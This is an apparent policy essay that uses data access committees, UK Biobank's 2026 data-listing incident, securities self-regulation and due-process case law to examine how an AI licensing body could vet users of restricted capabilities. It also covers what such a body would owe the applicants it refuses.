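AI companies have only recently begun vetting users of restricted capabilities, but for nearly two decades, panels called data access committees have been deciding which researchers may use sensitive genomic and health data. This data can help researchers find the causes of disease, but it can also harm the people who provided it, for example if someone identifies them from their records. *Data Access Committees* (Cheah and Piasecki, 2020) presents the committees as a way to reduce the harms of putting the data online for anyone to use, while keeping most of the benefits.

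These committees resemble an AI licensing body more closely than FINRA does, because the people they vet usually neither have a vote on the committee nor work for an organization that does. But the committees are not supervised SROs. Some consist of government employees, and most others act for whoever owns the data. They provide evidence about how well experts can vet strangers, but little about whether an industry body should employ those experts.

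### One request to dbGaP

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs dbGaP, the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes, which holds genetic and medical data from many studies. To request data on the genetics of bladder cancer, for example, a university epidemiologist names the dataset, describes her project and encloses a Data Use Certification from her university. Some datasets also require approval from an ethics board, according to *PP-GWAS*, a paper that used a dbGaP dataset.

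*Cloud-based biomedical data storage and analysis for genomic research* describes the usual process for a researcher requesting data from NIH. A signing official at her university, who can make commitments on its behalf, reviews the request first. It then goes to a data access committee, usually at the NIH institute responsible for the original study. The committee compares her project with the dataset's "data use limitations", which record what the participants agreed to. If they consented only to cancer research, the committee should refuse a study of heart disease, however good it is. The scientists who collected the data have no part in the decision.

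If the committee approves, the researcher must follow NIH's policy on genomic data and, on many platforms, sign a data use agreement. Approval lasts a year, and to continue she must report on her progress and apply for renewal. When the project ends, she must destroy her copies of the data.

NIH committees typically respond within several weeks, according to a note in *Genetic variants in recurrent euploid pregnancy loss*, a study whose data are in dbGaP. The whole process can take much longer. In a 2014 survey, *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*, 80 researchers who had used dbGaP estimated the time from filling in their first application to receiving the data. Thirty said less than three months, and 30 said three to four months. A deadline that applied only to an AI body's own review would not cover the time applicants spend collecting signatures.

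The universities' checks also varied. Of the same 80 researchers, 13 reported approval by a full ethics board and 30 reported a quicker review. Another 28 said their institution had waived ethics approval or did not require it.

NIH's committee therefore decides only whether a project fits the participants' consent, and relies on the university to know whether the researcher is trustworthy. This works reasonably well for people with a large employer, but the two penetration testers who started their own firm would have no one outside it to sign for them.

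### Who chooses the committee

The European Genome-phenome Archive stores similar data but leaves each depositor to name a committee that decides who may use them. This arrangement respects promises that the depositor made to participants, but it can also let the applicant's competitors decide whether to grant access.

Shabani, Dyke and colleagues (2015), in *Controlled Access under Review*, warn that scientists who produce a dataset and help run its access committee may withhold the data from others, for instance so they can publish first. Some committees count the producers' interests as a legitimate ground for refusal. *Better governance, better access* lists among the main criteria of UK committees whether a project would unreasonably damage the study's intellectual property or undermine its investigators' work.

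A depositor can avoid the conflict of interest by having outsiders decide who gets access. UK10K, a British project to sequence the genomes of thousands of people, put its data in the European archive and asked an existing committee at the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, to handle access requests. *‘Pop-Up’ Governance*, a study of how UK10K ran itself, describes that committee as experienced and having no stake in the outcome.

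AI developers are now in the same position as data depositors who run their own access committees. A developer has at least as strong a motive to refuse a rival's safety researcher access to its model as a geneticist protecting an unpublished result has to refuse a data request. The Wellcome arrangement suggests that a shared outside panel can remove this conflict of interest without a new law, if developers agree to use it.

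UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data on 500,000 volunteers, manages access to the data centrally, with one committee of its board overseeing all of it. More than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used the data, according to *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, an editorial in the medical journal *The BMJ*.

A report by UK Biobank's Oversight Committee describes the biobank's checks on users (UK Biobank 2026). An institution must show a record of legitimate health research and operate from a country not under UK, US or EU sanctions. Staff check each researcher's background and affiliation, and run every name through sanctions software. The project has to be health research in the public interest. The institution then signs a non-negotiable contract and reports every year on who has access and whether it has complied.

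UK Biobank controls access centrally, so it can ban a researcher from all the data it holds. If one committee in the European archive catches a researcher misusing data, that researcher could apply to another committee that may not have heard about it.

### Few refusals, and why

Data access committees approve most requests. *Data sharing in clinical trials* reports on two large cancer screening trials whose data the US National Cancer Institute shares with outside researchers. The UK's Medical Research Council, a public funder, has published figures for one of its committees (MRC, 2025).

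| Data | Period | Requests | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening trial for four cancers (PLCO) | November 2012 to October 2016 | 215 | 199 (93%) |
| Lung cancer screening trial (NLST) | November 2012 to October 2016 | 240 | 214 (89%) |
| MRC committee | 2023–24 | 8, including 4 extensions | 8, of which 5 with conditions |

When the National Cancer Institute refused a project, it was usually because the available data could not answer the researcher's question, which is a sensible reason but unrelated to danger. The MRC committee refused no new applications and took an average of six weeks to review each one, with a range of 2 to 15 weeks.

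Committees can vet carefully and still have high approval rates, because applicants can read the rules beforehand and most people with no plausible project probably never apply. Approval rates also do not show whether committees catch malicious applicants. If 10 of 10,000 applicants were malicious, a committee that approved 90 percent of requests could have caught all 10 or none. A committee learns about a bad approval only if the misuse comes to light.

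It can be hard to tell whether vetting has worked. In 2024, *The Guardian* reported that a group promoting racist pseudoscience had been filmed claiming to have UK Biobank data. UK Biobank replied in *A message to our participants* (2024) that it had never approved anyone the newspaper named. Its analysts read part of the transcript and concluded that the group was most likely discussing summary statistics that anyone can download. A search of the internet and dark web found no sign that unapproved researchers had the data. If UK Biobank was right, its vetting had worked, but the public had only the charity's own account to rely on.

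### When committees disagree

Data access committees differ in how they reach decisions. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, an international survey of committee members, reported that 41 percent of committees required unanimity, 41 percent required a majority, and 15 percent left the final decision to the chair.

A committee's voting rule can matter more than the applicant's merits. If three reviewers each independently have a 90 percent chance of approving an application, the committee approves it about 97 percent of the time under majority voting, but only 73 percent of the time if the vote must be unanimous. Real reviewers talk to one another, so the gap is probably smaller, but an AI licensing body with several panels would still need to give them all the same rule. It could also send some applications to two panels without telling either,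 and publish how often they disagreed.

Workload varies as much as procedure. In the same survey, 57 percent of committees received fewer than ten requests a month, while 17 percent received more than 100. About 37 percent sent every request to the full committee, so more than five people often read each request separately before meeting. Of the members surveyed, 71 percent said their job descriptions did not explicitly mention committee work.

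An AI body could not operate like this. If it received 10,000 applications a year and five people spent an hour on each, the reading alone would take 50,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 30 people. Part-time volunteers could advise on difficult cases or audit a sample of decisions, but paid staff would have to decide most routine cases.

*From the principles of genomic data sharing to the practices of data access committees* (Shabani, Knoppers and Borry, 2015) explains that committees, rather than individual researchers, usually make decisions about data access because the studies raise complicated ethical and legal questions. This is a good reason to have a committee review an unusual virology project, but a weaker one when a hospital's security team wants to analyse malware. The UK already handles requests for low-risk data through a light administrative check without a committee.

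### Letting software decide the easy cases

The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, has built a system called DUOS to automate part of the committees' work. It relies on the Data Use Ontology, a standard vocabulary for consent terms. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), an international standards group, approved the vocabulary in 2019, according to *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets*.

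Staff label each dataset with terms for the uses its participants allowed, and researchers label their requests in the same way. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* describes an algorithm that compares these labels. The terms form a hierarchy, so a dataset open to research in general is also open to biomedical research. A dataset limited to biomedical research is not open to, for example, a family history study with no medical purpose.

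Cabili, Lawson and colleagues compared the system with a human committee in a 2021 paper, *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight*. They could express 118 of 123 sets of consent terms in the standard vocabulary, and all 52 research proposals they tried. Whenever the algorithm decided a request, its decision matched the committee's.

The algorithm and the committee agreed perfectly on whether an applicant's stated purpose matched the stated limits. The algorithm takes the applicant's description as true, and the committee largely does too, which helps explain why they agree. An AI body could use similar software to check whether a request for penetration testing fits the licence tier the applicant wants. It would still need someone to call the organization being tested, such as a hospital, and confirm that it hired the testers.

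*Simplifying research access to genomics and health data with Library Cards* separates checking that a user is a legitimate researcher from deciding whether a particular project may use particular data. The paper proposes a reusable "Library Card" for the user, so that each database doesn't have to repeat the researcher check.

GA4GH has developed this idea into a technical standard called Passports. A passport is a collection of digitally signed statements, called visas, about one person. A university might issue a visa confirming that someone works there, and a data access committee might issue another confirming that it has approved her for a dataset. When she signs in to a database, its software checks who signed each visa and whether it has expired. The database's operators still decide which issuers' visas to accept.

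A passport system would work well for access licences. A licensing body could issue a visa for, say, defensive cyber work, and every developer could check it without seeing the applicant's criminal record or research plans. Hospitals, universities and certification bodies could issue visas too.

The main danger is that a visa may remain valid after the user's licence is withdrawn. If visas last for 30 days and developers do not recheck them, a user who loses her licence on the first day could keep her access for another four weeks. Visas for the most dangerous capabilities should expire within hours and renew automatically unless the body has withdrawn the licence. Sharing visas also means that a user approved by mistake gains access through every developer that accepts them.

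### UK Biobank's data for sale

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to report that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank's staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered advice or public statistics, but three appeared to offer participants' individual records, without names or addresses. One described data on all 500,000 participants. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

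The UK's data minister first told Parliament that three Chinese research institutions had legitimately downloaded the UK Biobank data listed for sale, according to AFP's *UK health data of 500,000 people listed for sale in China* (2026). But in June, UK Biobank's Oversight Committee reported that in two of the three cases, hospitals said a person not registered on the approved project had used a registered colleague's account. The unregistered users were a postgraduate researcher and a temporary employee. UK Biobank had no good way to verify the hospitals' explanations and did not know the sellers' motives.

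If the hospitals' accounts are true, stricter vetting of applicants would have made little difference in those two cases, because the people who took the data had never applied. The approved researchers might have passed any honesty check and still lent a colleague a password. An AI licensing body would face the same problem in every large organization it licensed. Physical security keys, which OpenAI already requires of individuals in its defensive cyber programme, make casual sharing harder, but a colleague can still borrow a key.

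UK Biobank let approved researchers download data until 2024, when it moved nearly all new work to an online platform. The platform blocked researchers from downloading the original files but let them export their results, which they needed to publish. UK Biobank believes the sellers altered the participants' records and exported them as if they were results. No one checked what was in the exported files, and the company that runs the platform looked for unusual downloads only afterwards.

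UK Biobank knew about this gap and was already buying an automated checking system, due in 2027. Nearly 5,000 researchers used the platform each month, and UK Biobank estimated that checking their files by hand would take about 80 full-time staff, or one for roughly every 60 researchers.

The Oversight Committee's independent risk expert noted that UK Biobank's own monitoring had not detected any of the listings. UK Biobank might never have found out about them without the email.

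### Careless users and missing confirmations

Other researchers exposed data by accident. Journals encourage scientists to publish their computer code, and some uploaded participants' data along with it. *The BMJ*'s editorial counted at least 80 legal notices from UK Biobank asking the code-sharing site GitHub to remove such files. *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*, by a privacy researcher who posts as Cynddl, later counted 110 notices, covering 197 code repositories by 170 developers. UK Biobank now scans for such files daily, and has suspended a major US university because one of its researchers was careless.

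Old copies of the data are a larger problem. Researchers had to delete their data when a project ended, but about 700 institutions had not confirmed the deletion. Many may simply have forgotten the paperwork. UK Biobank's contract allowed it to audit them, but before the listings appeared it had relied mainly on reminders and annual declarations.

medConfidential's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again*, by a British group that campaigns for medical privacy, objects to how UK Biobank described its safeguards. The charity said it followed the Five Safes, a standard set of principles for sharing data. One of them, "safe outputs", normally means that someone screens results before they leave a secure system. UK Biobank used it to mean that staff reviewed researchers' publications, by which time any data would already have left. The criticism is fair, and an AI body could make the same mistake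 if it counted a licensee's annual report as monitoring.

UK Biobank banned whole hospitals and began closing their other projects, so researchers who had nothing to do with the listings lost access. The source of the remaining listing is still unclear. A screenshot matched data that UK Biobank had supplied to a Beijing hospital, but the dataset the hospital obtained from the seller matched a different project, in Shanghai. UK Biobank banned the Beijing hospital and its partner while it investigated. This may be a reasonable precaution, but UK Biobank had not yet established that either hospital had done anything wrong.

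At the government's request, UK Biobank also closed the platform to everyone, and emailed 28,582 researchers to tell them. It expected to reopen in early May. In October, an outside security firm confirmed that the platform met its requirements, but UK Biobank was still waiting for official approval in November, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester has scheduled a meeting for 16 December to explain the staged reopening to its researchers (*UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026)). Some researchers had missed thesis deadlines or worried about losing grants. Like Anthropic when it suspended Fable 5 in June, UK Biobank could not separate acceptable users from unacceptable ones and shut everyone out.

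Under the stricter terms for returning, researchers and their institutions must be up to date with training, annual reports and proof of deletion, according to Collins (2026) in *UKB-RAP*, a notice from UK Biobank's chief executive. This gives a university a reason to chase a laboratory that has ignored reminders for years, because its other researchers could lose access if the laboratory doesn't respond. An AI body could similarly make an organization's renewal depend on its whole record, although a large university would need time to correct a mistake before losing all its access.

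Penalties work better if users know about them in advance. But most data sharing agreements do not specify what happens after a breach, according to *Considerations for an integrated population health databank in Africa*, a review of practice at health databanks.

### Barring whole countries

NIH has taken a much blunter approach. On 2 April 2025 it announced that institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela would lose access to its controlled databases two days later. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) includes Hong Kong and Macau in the ban and cites federal rules against giving "countries of concern" sensitive data about Americans. A spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that NIH also ended projects already under way (*NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*). One of the databases held cancer statistics that scientists in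 China used heavily.

A country rule is easy to apply and requires no judgement about anyone's character. It also addresses the risk that a government forces an honest researcher to hand over data, which vetting individuals cannot do. The same rule at UK Biobank would have excluded all the hospitals connected with the three listings.

The rule would also have turned away about one in five of UK Biobank's successful applications, the share that came from China according to *The BMJ*'s editorial. The person whose warning exposed the sale was probably a researcher in China. The rule would not have stopped the careless researcher at the American university. NIH's rule depends on where an institution is, so a Chinese scientist at a US university can still apply through that university. But the Commerce Department's order in June 2026 covered foreign nationals wherever they worked.

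### How AI access differs from data

Someone who downloads a dataset can keep it forever. *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean for the Health Data Research Service*, from the British health policy think tank PHG Foundation, observes that oversight can weaken quickly once data leave the holder's control. Because restricted AI models stay on the developer's servers, the developer can cut off a user within minutes and does not have to ask institutions whether they have deleted their copies.

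This is a large advantage, but it protects only the model, and users can copy the model's answers as easily as a spreadsheet. UK Biobank could in principle keep its raw data on the platform and release only harmless summaries. An AI developer would find it harder to release only harmless answers, because an honest licensee often needs exactly the dangerous one.

Checking therefore has to happen while the licensee is using the model. In *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026) similarly argue from the Xianyu listings that oversight should continue after approval, in proportion to the risk. Manual checks at UK Biobank's ratio would take about 160 staff for 10,000 licensees, and a busy licensee could produce far more answers in a day than a geneticist produces results in a month. Software would have to do most of the reading and pass suspicious cases to people.

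The developers would hold the logs, so the licensing body would not automatically see any of this. If a customer misused a model, the body might depend on the developer's account, much as UK Biobank depended on the hospitals. The body should have the right to inspect any licensee's logs, and it should inspect a random sample without waiting for a complaint or an anonymous email.

The other big difference is who a mistake harms. Misuse of health data mainly harms the people in the dataset, who agreed to take part and can withdraw. By 22 May, 158 of the about 425,000 participants whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing because of the listings. Victims of a cyberattack or an engineered virus would not have agreed to take part and could not withdraw.

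A data access committee can also compare a request with the consent form. No such document exists for a restricted AI capability, so an AI body would have to write its own standard for how much risk the public should bear. Its reviewers would disagree about that risk more often than a committee disagrees about whether a bladder cancer study counts as cancer research, so DUOS's perfect record would be a poor guide to how well software could review requests for AI capabilities.

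## What a refused applicant is owed

Any vetting system will refuse some honest people. In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, a fairly good system wrongly refused about 500. The two penetration testers who left a consultancy to serve three small hospitals might be among them and get an email saying only that they had not qualified. The reviewer might have confused one of them with a criminal of the same name, but they would have no way to find out. They could wrongly guess that their firm was too new or that the self-taught partner needed a certificate.

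### Seven possible rights

A fair procedure can include up to seven rights, which guard against different mistakes. Some are harder to grant when the evidence is secret or when explaining a refusal would show people how to evade the checks.

| Right | What it protects against | Cost when the evidence is secret or would teach evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Losing access, or waiting for it, without knowing that someone has decided | May warn a suspect whom the police are watching |
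| Reasons | Unpublished rules, and grounds that have nothing to do with danger | A criminal learns what to change next time |
| Sight of the evidence | Mistaken identity, false reports, clerical errors | Can expose informants and detection methods |
| A chance to answer | Innocent facts that look suspicious | Gives a liar practice |
| An impartial decider | Developers who want to keep out rivals or critics | Few people have both a security clearance and no stake in the result |
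| A time limit | Refusal by delay | May force a decision before intelligence agencies reply |
| An outside appeal | Mistakes the body shares or would rather not admit | More people must see the secret evidence |

A criminal would learn nothing useful from most reasons for refusal. Anthropic already publishes its one-year minimum for small testing firms, so telling a firm that it failed to meet the minimum does no harm. But telling a ransomware gang that its payment card matched one from an earlier attack would only lead it to buy another card. In many such cases, the body could still tell the applicant that it believes they are connected with earlier misuse, while keeping its method secret, so that an honest applicant would at least have something specific to deny.

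### The broker who lost his telephone lines

Harold Silver ran two securities firms in Dallas that did not belong to the New York Stock Exchange. They relied on private telephone lines to member firms for current prices. Members needed the Exchange's approval for these lines, which it gave temporarily in 1958. The following February it ordered the members to disconnect the lines. Silver telephoned, wrote and travelled to New York to ask why, but officials told him the Exchange did not disclose its reasons. One of the two firms soon stopped operating, according to the firms.

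An AI licensing body would have the same kind of power over people outside its membership.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Silver's firms in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963). Competitors who jointly refuse to supply a business normally break the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. The Exchange argued that Congress had given it a duty to regulate its members. The Court agreed that this duty covered members' dealings with outsiders, since a dishonest outsider could harm investors through a member. But it held that the Exchange was exempt from antitrust law only as far as self-regulation required, and self-regulation did not require it to hide its reasons or deny Silver a hearing. At the time, the SEC could not review how an exchange applied its rules in a particular case, so antitrust suits provided review that the SEC could not.

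The Exchange disclosed most of its reasons during the lawsuit, but the Court declined to consider whether they were good, because it thought nobody could reliably work out afterwards what a fair hearing would have decided. Justice Stewart objected in dissent that a proven swindler could therefore collect triple damages, and that some dangers might call for action before a hearing. The majority answered that the Exchange already gave hearings to its own members, whose misconduct was just as urgent to address. It also suggested protecting informants with closed hearings, which an AI licensing body could use too.

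*Silver* has less force today because in 1975 Congress gave the SEC the power of review it had lacked, which the Court had said would make for a different case. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court added that antitrust law does not itself require joint ventures to follow any procedure. A buying cooperative of about 100 office supply shops had expelled one of its members without explanation. The Court said the shop had to show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something competitors needed.

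*Silver* therefore matters mainly for a voluntary body such as SAFA, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. If those companies jointly refused a security firm, a court would ask how much the firm needed their models in order to compete. A fair hearing would not make an otherwise illegal boycott legal, though it might prevent the refusal and the resulting lawsuit.

### From FINRA to the SEC and the courts

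A supervised SRO must follow a procedure set by statute. When FINRA considers refusing someone membership or limiting their access to a member's services, the U.S. Code requires it to tell them the specific grounds it is considering, hear their answer, keep a record and put the grounds for its decision in writing. Stock exchanges have the same duty of fair procedure. A brokerage firm that FINRA refuses to admit can appeal first to the National Adjudicatory Council, an appeals panel within FINRA.

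The applicant can then ask the SEC to review the decision. The U.S. Code's *Section 19(d) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934* (1988) covers both refusals of membership and limits on access to services, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Applications for review of final disciplinary sanctions* (1995) sets the same application procedure for both. The applicant normally has 30 days to file. The SEC can decide the case on FINRA's record and the parties' arguments, without hearing witnesses.

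The SEC must uphold a refusal if the stated grounds are true, FINRA followed its own rules, and those rules and the way FINRA applied them fit the purposes of the Exchange Act. It must cancel the refusal if any of these conditions is not met, or if the refusal burdens competition unnecessarily. An applicant who loses at the SEC has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the decision. The court accepts the SEC's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

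Suppose an AI statute copied this test, and the body refused the two testers because its rules required a firm to be at least a year old and theirs was eight months old. The body would have applied its rule correctly, so the testers could win only by showing that the rule did not fit the statute's purpose or unnecessarily protected larger firms from competition. A freelancer who never applied because the rules admit only organizations might have nothing to appeal. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that Section 19(d) does not cover challenges to general fee rules that target nobody in particular, and a court could reason similarly about rules on who may apply. An AI statute should therefore let people petition for a rule change without first being refused.

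### When the Constitution applies

The government may not take away someone's liberty or property without due process of law. How much process this requires depends on a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which a man named George Eldridge argued that officials should have held a hearing before stopping his disability benefits. The U.S. Supreme Court weighs three things:

- the private interest at stake
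- the risk of error under the existing procedure, and how much another safeguard would probably reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

Roughly, a safeguard is worth having if the total harm from the errors it prevents would outweigh the burden of providing it. The Court in *Mathews* gave no numbers, and it warned that bare statistics rarely show whether a procedure is fair. The parties had offered reversal rates from 3.3 to 58.6 percent, depending on how they counted.

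Eldridge lost. Officials had offered him a summary of the evidence, access to his file and a chance to reply in writing, and he could have a hearing later, with back payments if he won. His case also depended mainly on doctors' reports, which a hearing would do little to clarify. The Court contrasted his case with *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which it had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare. Welfare recipients could be destitute while they waited, and their cases often depended on whether witnesses were telling the truth.

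Much of an application for AI access resembles Eldridge's file, because a reviewer can check a certificate or a business registration without meeting anyone. A doubt about whether the testers work for three hospitals is more like *Goldberg*, and a short video call could help resolve it. Delay is also more harmful than it was for Eldridge, because the body could not give the testers back a year of lost contracts. But a mistaken approval could lead to an attack on a hospital, which is far more harmful than an overpaid benefit.

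Due process restricts only the government, however. Courts have generally treated FINRA as a private body for this purpose, as a federal appeals court did with its predecessor in *Desiderio v. National Association of Securities Dealers* (1999). An applicant might have no constitutional claim against a self-regulatory body for AI, but could have one against the supervising agency if it issued or upheld the refusal. Having an agency official sign contested refusals, which helps with the nondelegation problem, would also make those refusals subject to due process.

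Even then, the applicant would need a protected interest. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that merely hoping for a benefit is not enough. A statute under which the body "shall" license everyone who meets its criteria would give applicants a much stronger claim than one under which it "may". Applicants could also cite *Willner v. Committee on Character and Fitness* (1963), in which the Court required New York to let a would-be lawyer answer the accusations against him, although exclusion from a profession is more serious than losing access to one tool.

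### Doctors, dentists and "sole discretion"

Judge-made common law can also require private bodies to follow a fair procedure. In 1944 California's highest court stopped a union from denying Black shipyard workers full membership while its agreement with the employer made membership a condition of the job. The court compared the union to an innkeeper, who by law had long needed a good reason to turn travellers away.

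The California Supreme Court's *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life Ins. Co.* (2000) extended this line of cases to insurers. MetLife had removed Louis Potvin, an obstetrician, from its lists of preferred doctors, which had 16,000 participants, without saying why. When he pressed for an explanation, it said he had more malpractice suits than its standard allowed. His contract let either side end the arrangement without cause, but the court held by four votes to three that such a clause cannot override a right to fair procedure. To have that right, Potvin would have to show that MetLife was powerful enough that removal from its lists significantly impaired an ordinary, competent doctor's ability to practise in the area.

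The court described an earlier dispute that is closer to the testers' situation. Orthodontists' associations rejected a dentist named Pinsker because his business partner lacked the required training. They investigated but gave Pinsker no chance to reply. The court ruled in 1974 that such a decision must be "both substantively rational and procedurally fair", and that the associations' investigation was not procedurally fair. An AI body that refused the firm because one partner had no certificate would make the same mistake if it didn't let the firm reply.

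OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco and reserve wide discretion over access. A refused firm could cite *Potvin* but would probably lose today, because an ordinary tester can still work with other tools. The argument would be stronger against a shared licensing body, whose refusal would apply at every developer. People who already hold a benefit tend to get more protection than first-time applicants, so a firm that lost its licence would have a better case than one that never had one.

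Justice Brown, dissenting in *Potvin*, complained that insurers could not know in advance whether they were powerful enough to owe anyone a hearing. The simplest solution for an AI body is to give every refused applicant a chance to answer.

### The European rules for online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act shows how a fair procedure can work on a very large scale. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account for breaking its rules must give specific reasons. The user then has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform cannot let software alone decide the complaint. Very small platforms are mostly exempt from the complaint rules.

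If the complaint fails, the user can choose an independent dispute body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide. Users pay little or nothing, and the platform pays the fees when the user wins. The decision does not bind the platform, and either side can still go to court.

These rights protect existing platform users over the content they post, so they probably do not cover someone whom a developer refuses a higher tier of AI access. Copying them exactly would also be unwise. Dispute bodies earn fees from the cases they attract, which gives them a reason to please the users who choose them. Refused applicants would look for the most lenient body, so an AI scheme should assign cases at random. The dispute body's decisions would also have to bind the licensing body, or an applicant could win and still be unable to use the model.

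### Secret evidence and the no-fly list

In 2004 an FBI agent misunderstood the instructions on a form and ticked the wrong boxes, which put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the US no-fly list. Police detained her at San Francisco airport the following January. The government fought for years to keep the details secret, and the agent's mistake came out only when her lawsuit reached trial in late 2013.

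Other travellers challenged the redress system itself. For years, the government would neither confirm nor deny that someone was on the list. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon applied the *Mathews* test and held that 13 travellers were entitled to know whether they were on it and to be told enough of the reasons to respond. The government then told seven of them that they were not on the list.

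Under the revised procedure, American citizens and permanent residents whom an airline has turned away can learn whether they are on the No Fly List and ask why. The government gives an unclassified summary of its reasons when it can do so safely, but sometimes it gives only some reasons or none. It does not hand over the underlying evidence or hold a live hearing. A federal appeals court upheld the procedure as applied to the travellers still suing in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019).

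Summaries help people who can explain a suspicious fact. They would not have helped Ibrahim, because a summary of a wrongly completed form would only have repeated the error. To catch such an error, someone independent has to read the original file. In Britain, special advocates have done this in some immigration and security cases since 1997. These security-cleared lawyers see the secret evidence and challenge it on the person's behalf, but after reading it they generally cannot discuss the case with that person without permission. In 2009, the House of Lords ruled that terrorism suspects under restrictions must still learn enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions.

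A government can also avoid a ruling by giving the plaintiff what they sued for. The US government took Yonas Fikre off the no-fly list during his lawsuit, then argued that there was nothing left to decide. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the government had not shown that it would not put him back on the list for the same reasons. An AI body should have to record why it reversed each refusal. Otherwise, it could quietly admit the applicants who sue and keep refusing others like them.

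### Must the body justify itself to the people it refuses?

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin dealt with a similar problem in health care, where insurers refuse to pay for some treatments and patients disagree about which refusals are fair. Since people may never agree, Daniels and Sabin proposed four conditions for a legitimate decision, together called "accountability for reasonableness". The decision and its reasons must be public. The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant. People must be able to appeal, and the organization must revise its decisions when new evidence or arguments call for it. Someone must enforce the first three conditions.

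An AI body could meet the first condition by publishing its criteria and short, anonymous accounts of its decisions. If these showed that it had refused 20 small firms solely because they were less than a year old, outsiders could ask whether the rule reduced any danger. Under the relevance condition, the body could refuse an applicant for poorly protected logins, but not for criticizing a developer. The supervising agency would enforce these conditions.

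The second condition is the weak point, because fair-minded people also disagree about which reasons are relevant. Some would see Anthropic's caution about governments that could seize an organization's access as obviously sensible, while others would say it punishes researchers for where they live. Under the four conditions, the body would have to argue its position openly, but that would not settle who is right. A body could also publish its reasons, hear every appeal and still make bad decisions, so somebody outside it should check a sample of the outcomes.

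Publishing licensing criteria is riskier than publishing an insurer's criteria, because patients cannot use an insurer's criteria to attack anyone. The licensing body can reduce the risk by publishing what applicants must prove but keeping secret how it detects lies.

The testers can object to an arbitrary refusal even if nobody has a right to a dangerous tool. Some might argue that a refusal takes nothing from testers who were never entitled to a model that writes exploits, so the body owes them no explanation. That is a good argument against a right to access, and it supports making applicants prove that they are suitable, but it does not justify arbitrary refusals. Congress had no duty to create disability benefits, yet once it had done so, officials could not take Eldridge's away without due process. A private seller can usually choose its customers because they can go elsewhere, whereas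 a refusal by the licensing body would cut the testers off from every developer at once while their competitors kept access. It would also harm the hospitals, which never applied for anything.

### What developers offer now

OpenAI tells people who fail verification for its cyber programme, Daybreak, that its support staff cannot override the result or describe the checks behind it. The system sometimes lets them try again. OpenAI does tell users what the problem is when it withdraws access because their plan or security settings no longer qualify. It apologized to the users it removed because of a fault in its own verification and invited them to reapply, but did not guarantee restored access.

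Users describe such refusals on OpenAI's forum, though nobody has checked their claims. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher says that Anthropic approved him at once but OpenAI refused him, although he had passed the identity check run by its contractor, Persona. A support worker replied that verification "does not support retries or appeals". Another user, in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, asked only whether OpenAI's record matched Persona's result. Support staff repeatedly answered that they could not disclose further reasons. Checking for a mismatch would reveal nothing to a criminal, and it might uncover the kind of clerical error that put Ibrahim on the no-fly list.

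A third user reports in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* that he lost access because his payment plan no longer qualified, and could not get it back after upgrading. OpenAI's terms allow it to suspend or end an organization's access without a refund, at its sole discretion, if it considers this necessary for safety or to protect its business.

Anthropic suggests that refused applicants check for simple mistakes, such as applying from the wrong account, before they reapply, but reapplying is of little use to someone who doesn't know what went wrong. According to its identity verification page, staff can consult a person's records to review an appeal, but Anthropic describes no appeal against a refusal in its cyber programme.

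| Right | OpenAI's cyber programme | Anthropic's cyber programme | Minimum for a licensing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Result on screen, or a notice of withdrawal | Email | Written decision |
| Reasons | No details of the verification checks | General grounds published; no promise of individual reasons | The criterion the applicant failed, and what evidence would meet it |
| Evidence | No right to see it | Applicants can download their own application | The file, or a summary and a cleared advocate |
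| Chance to answer | Another attempt, if the system offers one | May ask for more information; reapply after seven days | Written reply, and a call if honesty is in doubt |
| Decider | Company staff | Company staff, with the US government for the top tier | A second reviewer with no ties to developers |
| Time limit | None published | Targets of two days or two weeks for the lower tiers | Ten working days for the second review |
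| Outside appeal | None described | None described | Supervising agency within 30 days, then a court |

### The testers' appeal

Under the minimum procedure, the body would tell the two testers that their firm was too new and that one of them had no recognized certificate. It would also list the alternatives it accepts, such as an exam or confirmation from the hospitals. A second reviewer would call the hospitals and decide within ten working days. If that reviewer also refused them, an official at the supervising agency would review the file from scratch, free of charge.

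Secret evidence would make the case much harder. Suppose a developer's logs showed that someone had attacked a company from the self-taught tester's home internet connection. If the body told her only that it had information linking her to earlier misuse, she could deny the misuse but might not think to mention that she had a lodger at the time. An advocate who saw the logs would want to ask who else had lived in her home, but that question could reveal how the developer traces attackers. The advocate could take the question to the agency official, who might approve a more general one about who had used her equipment or home in the past two years.

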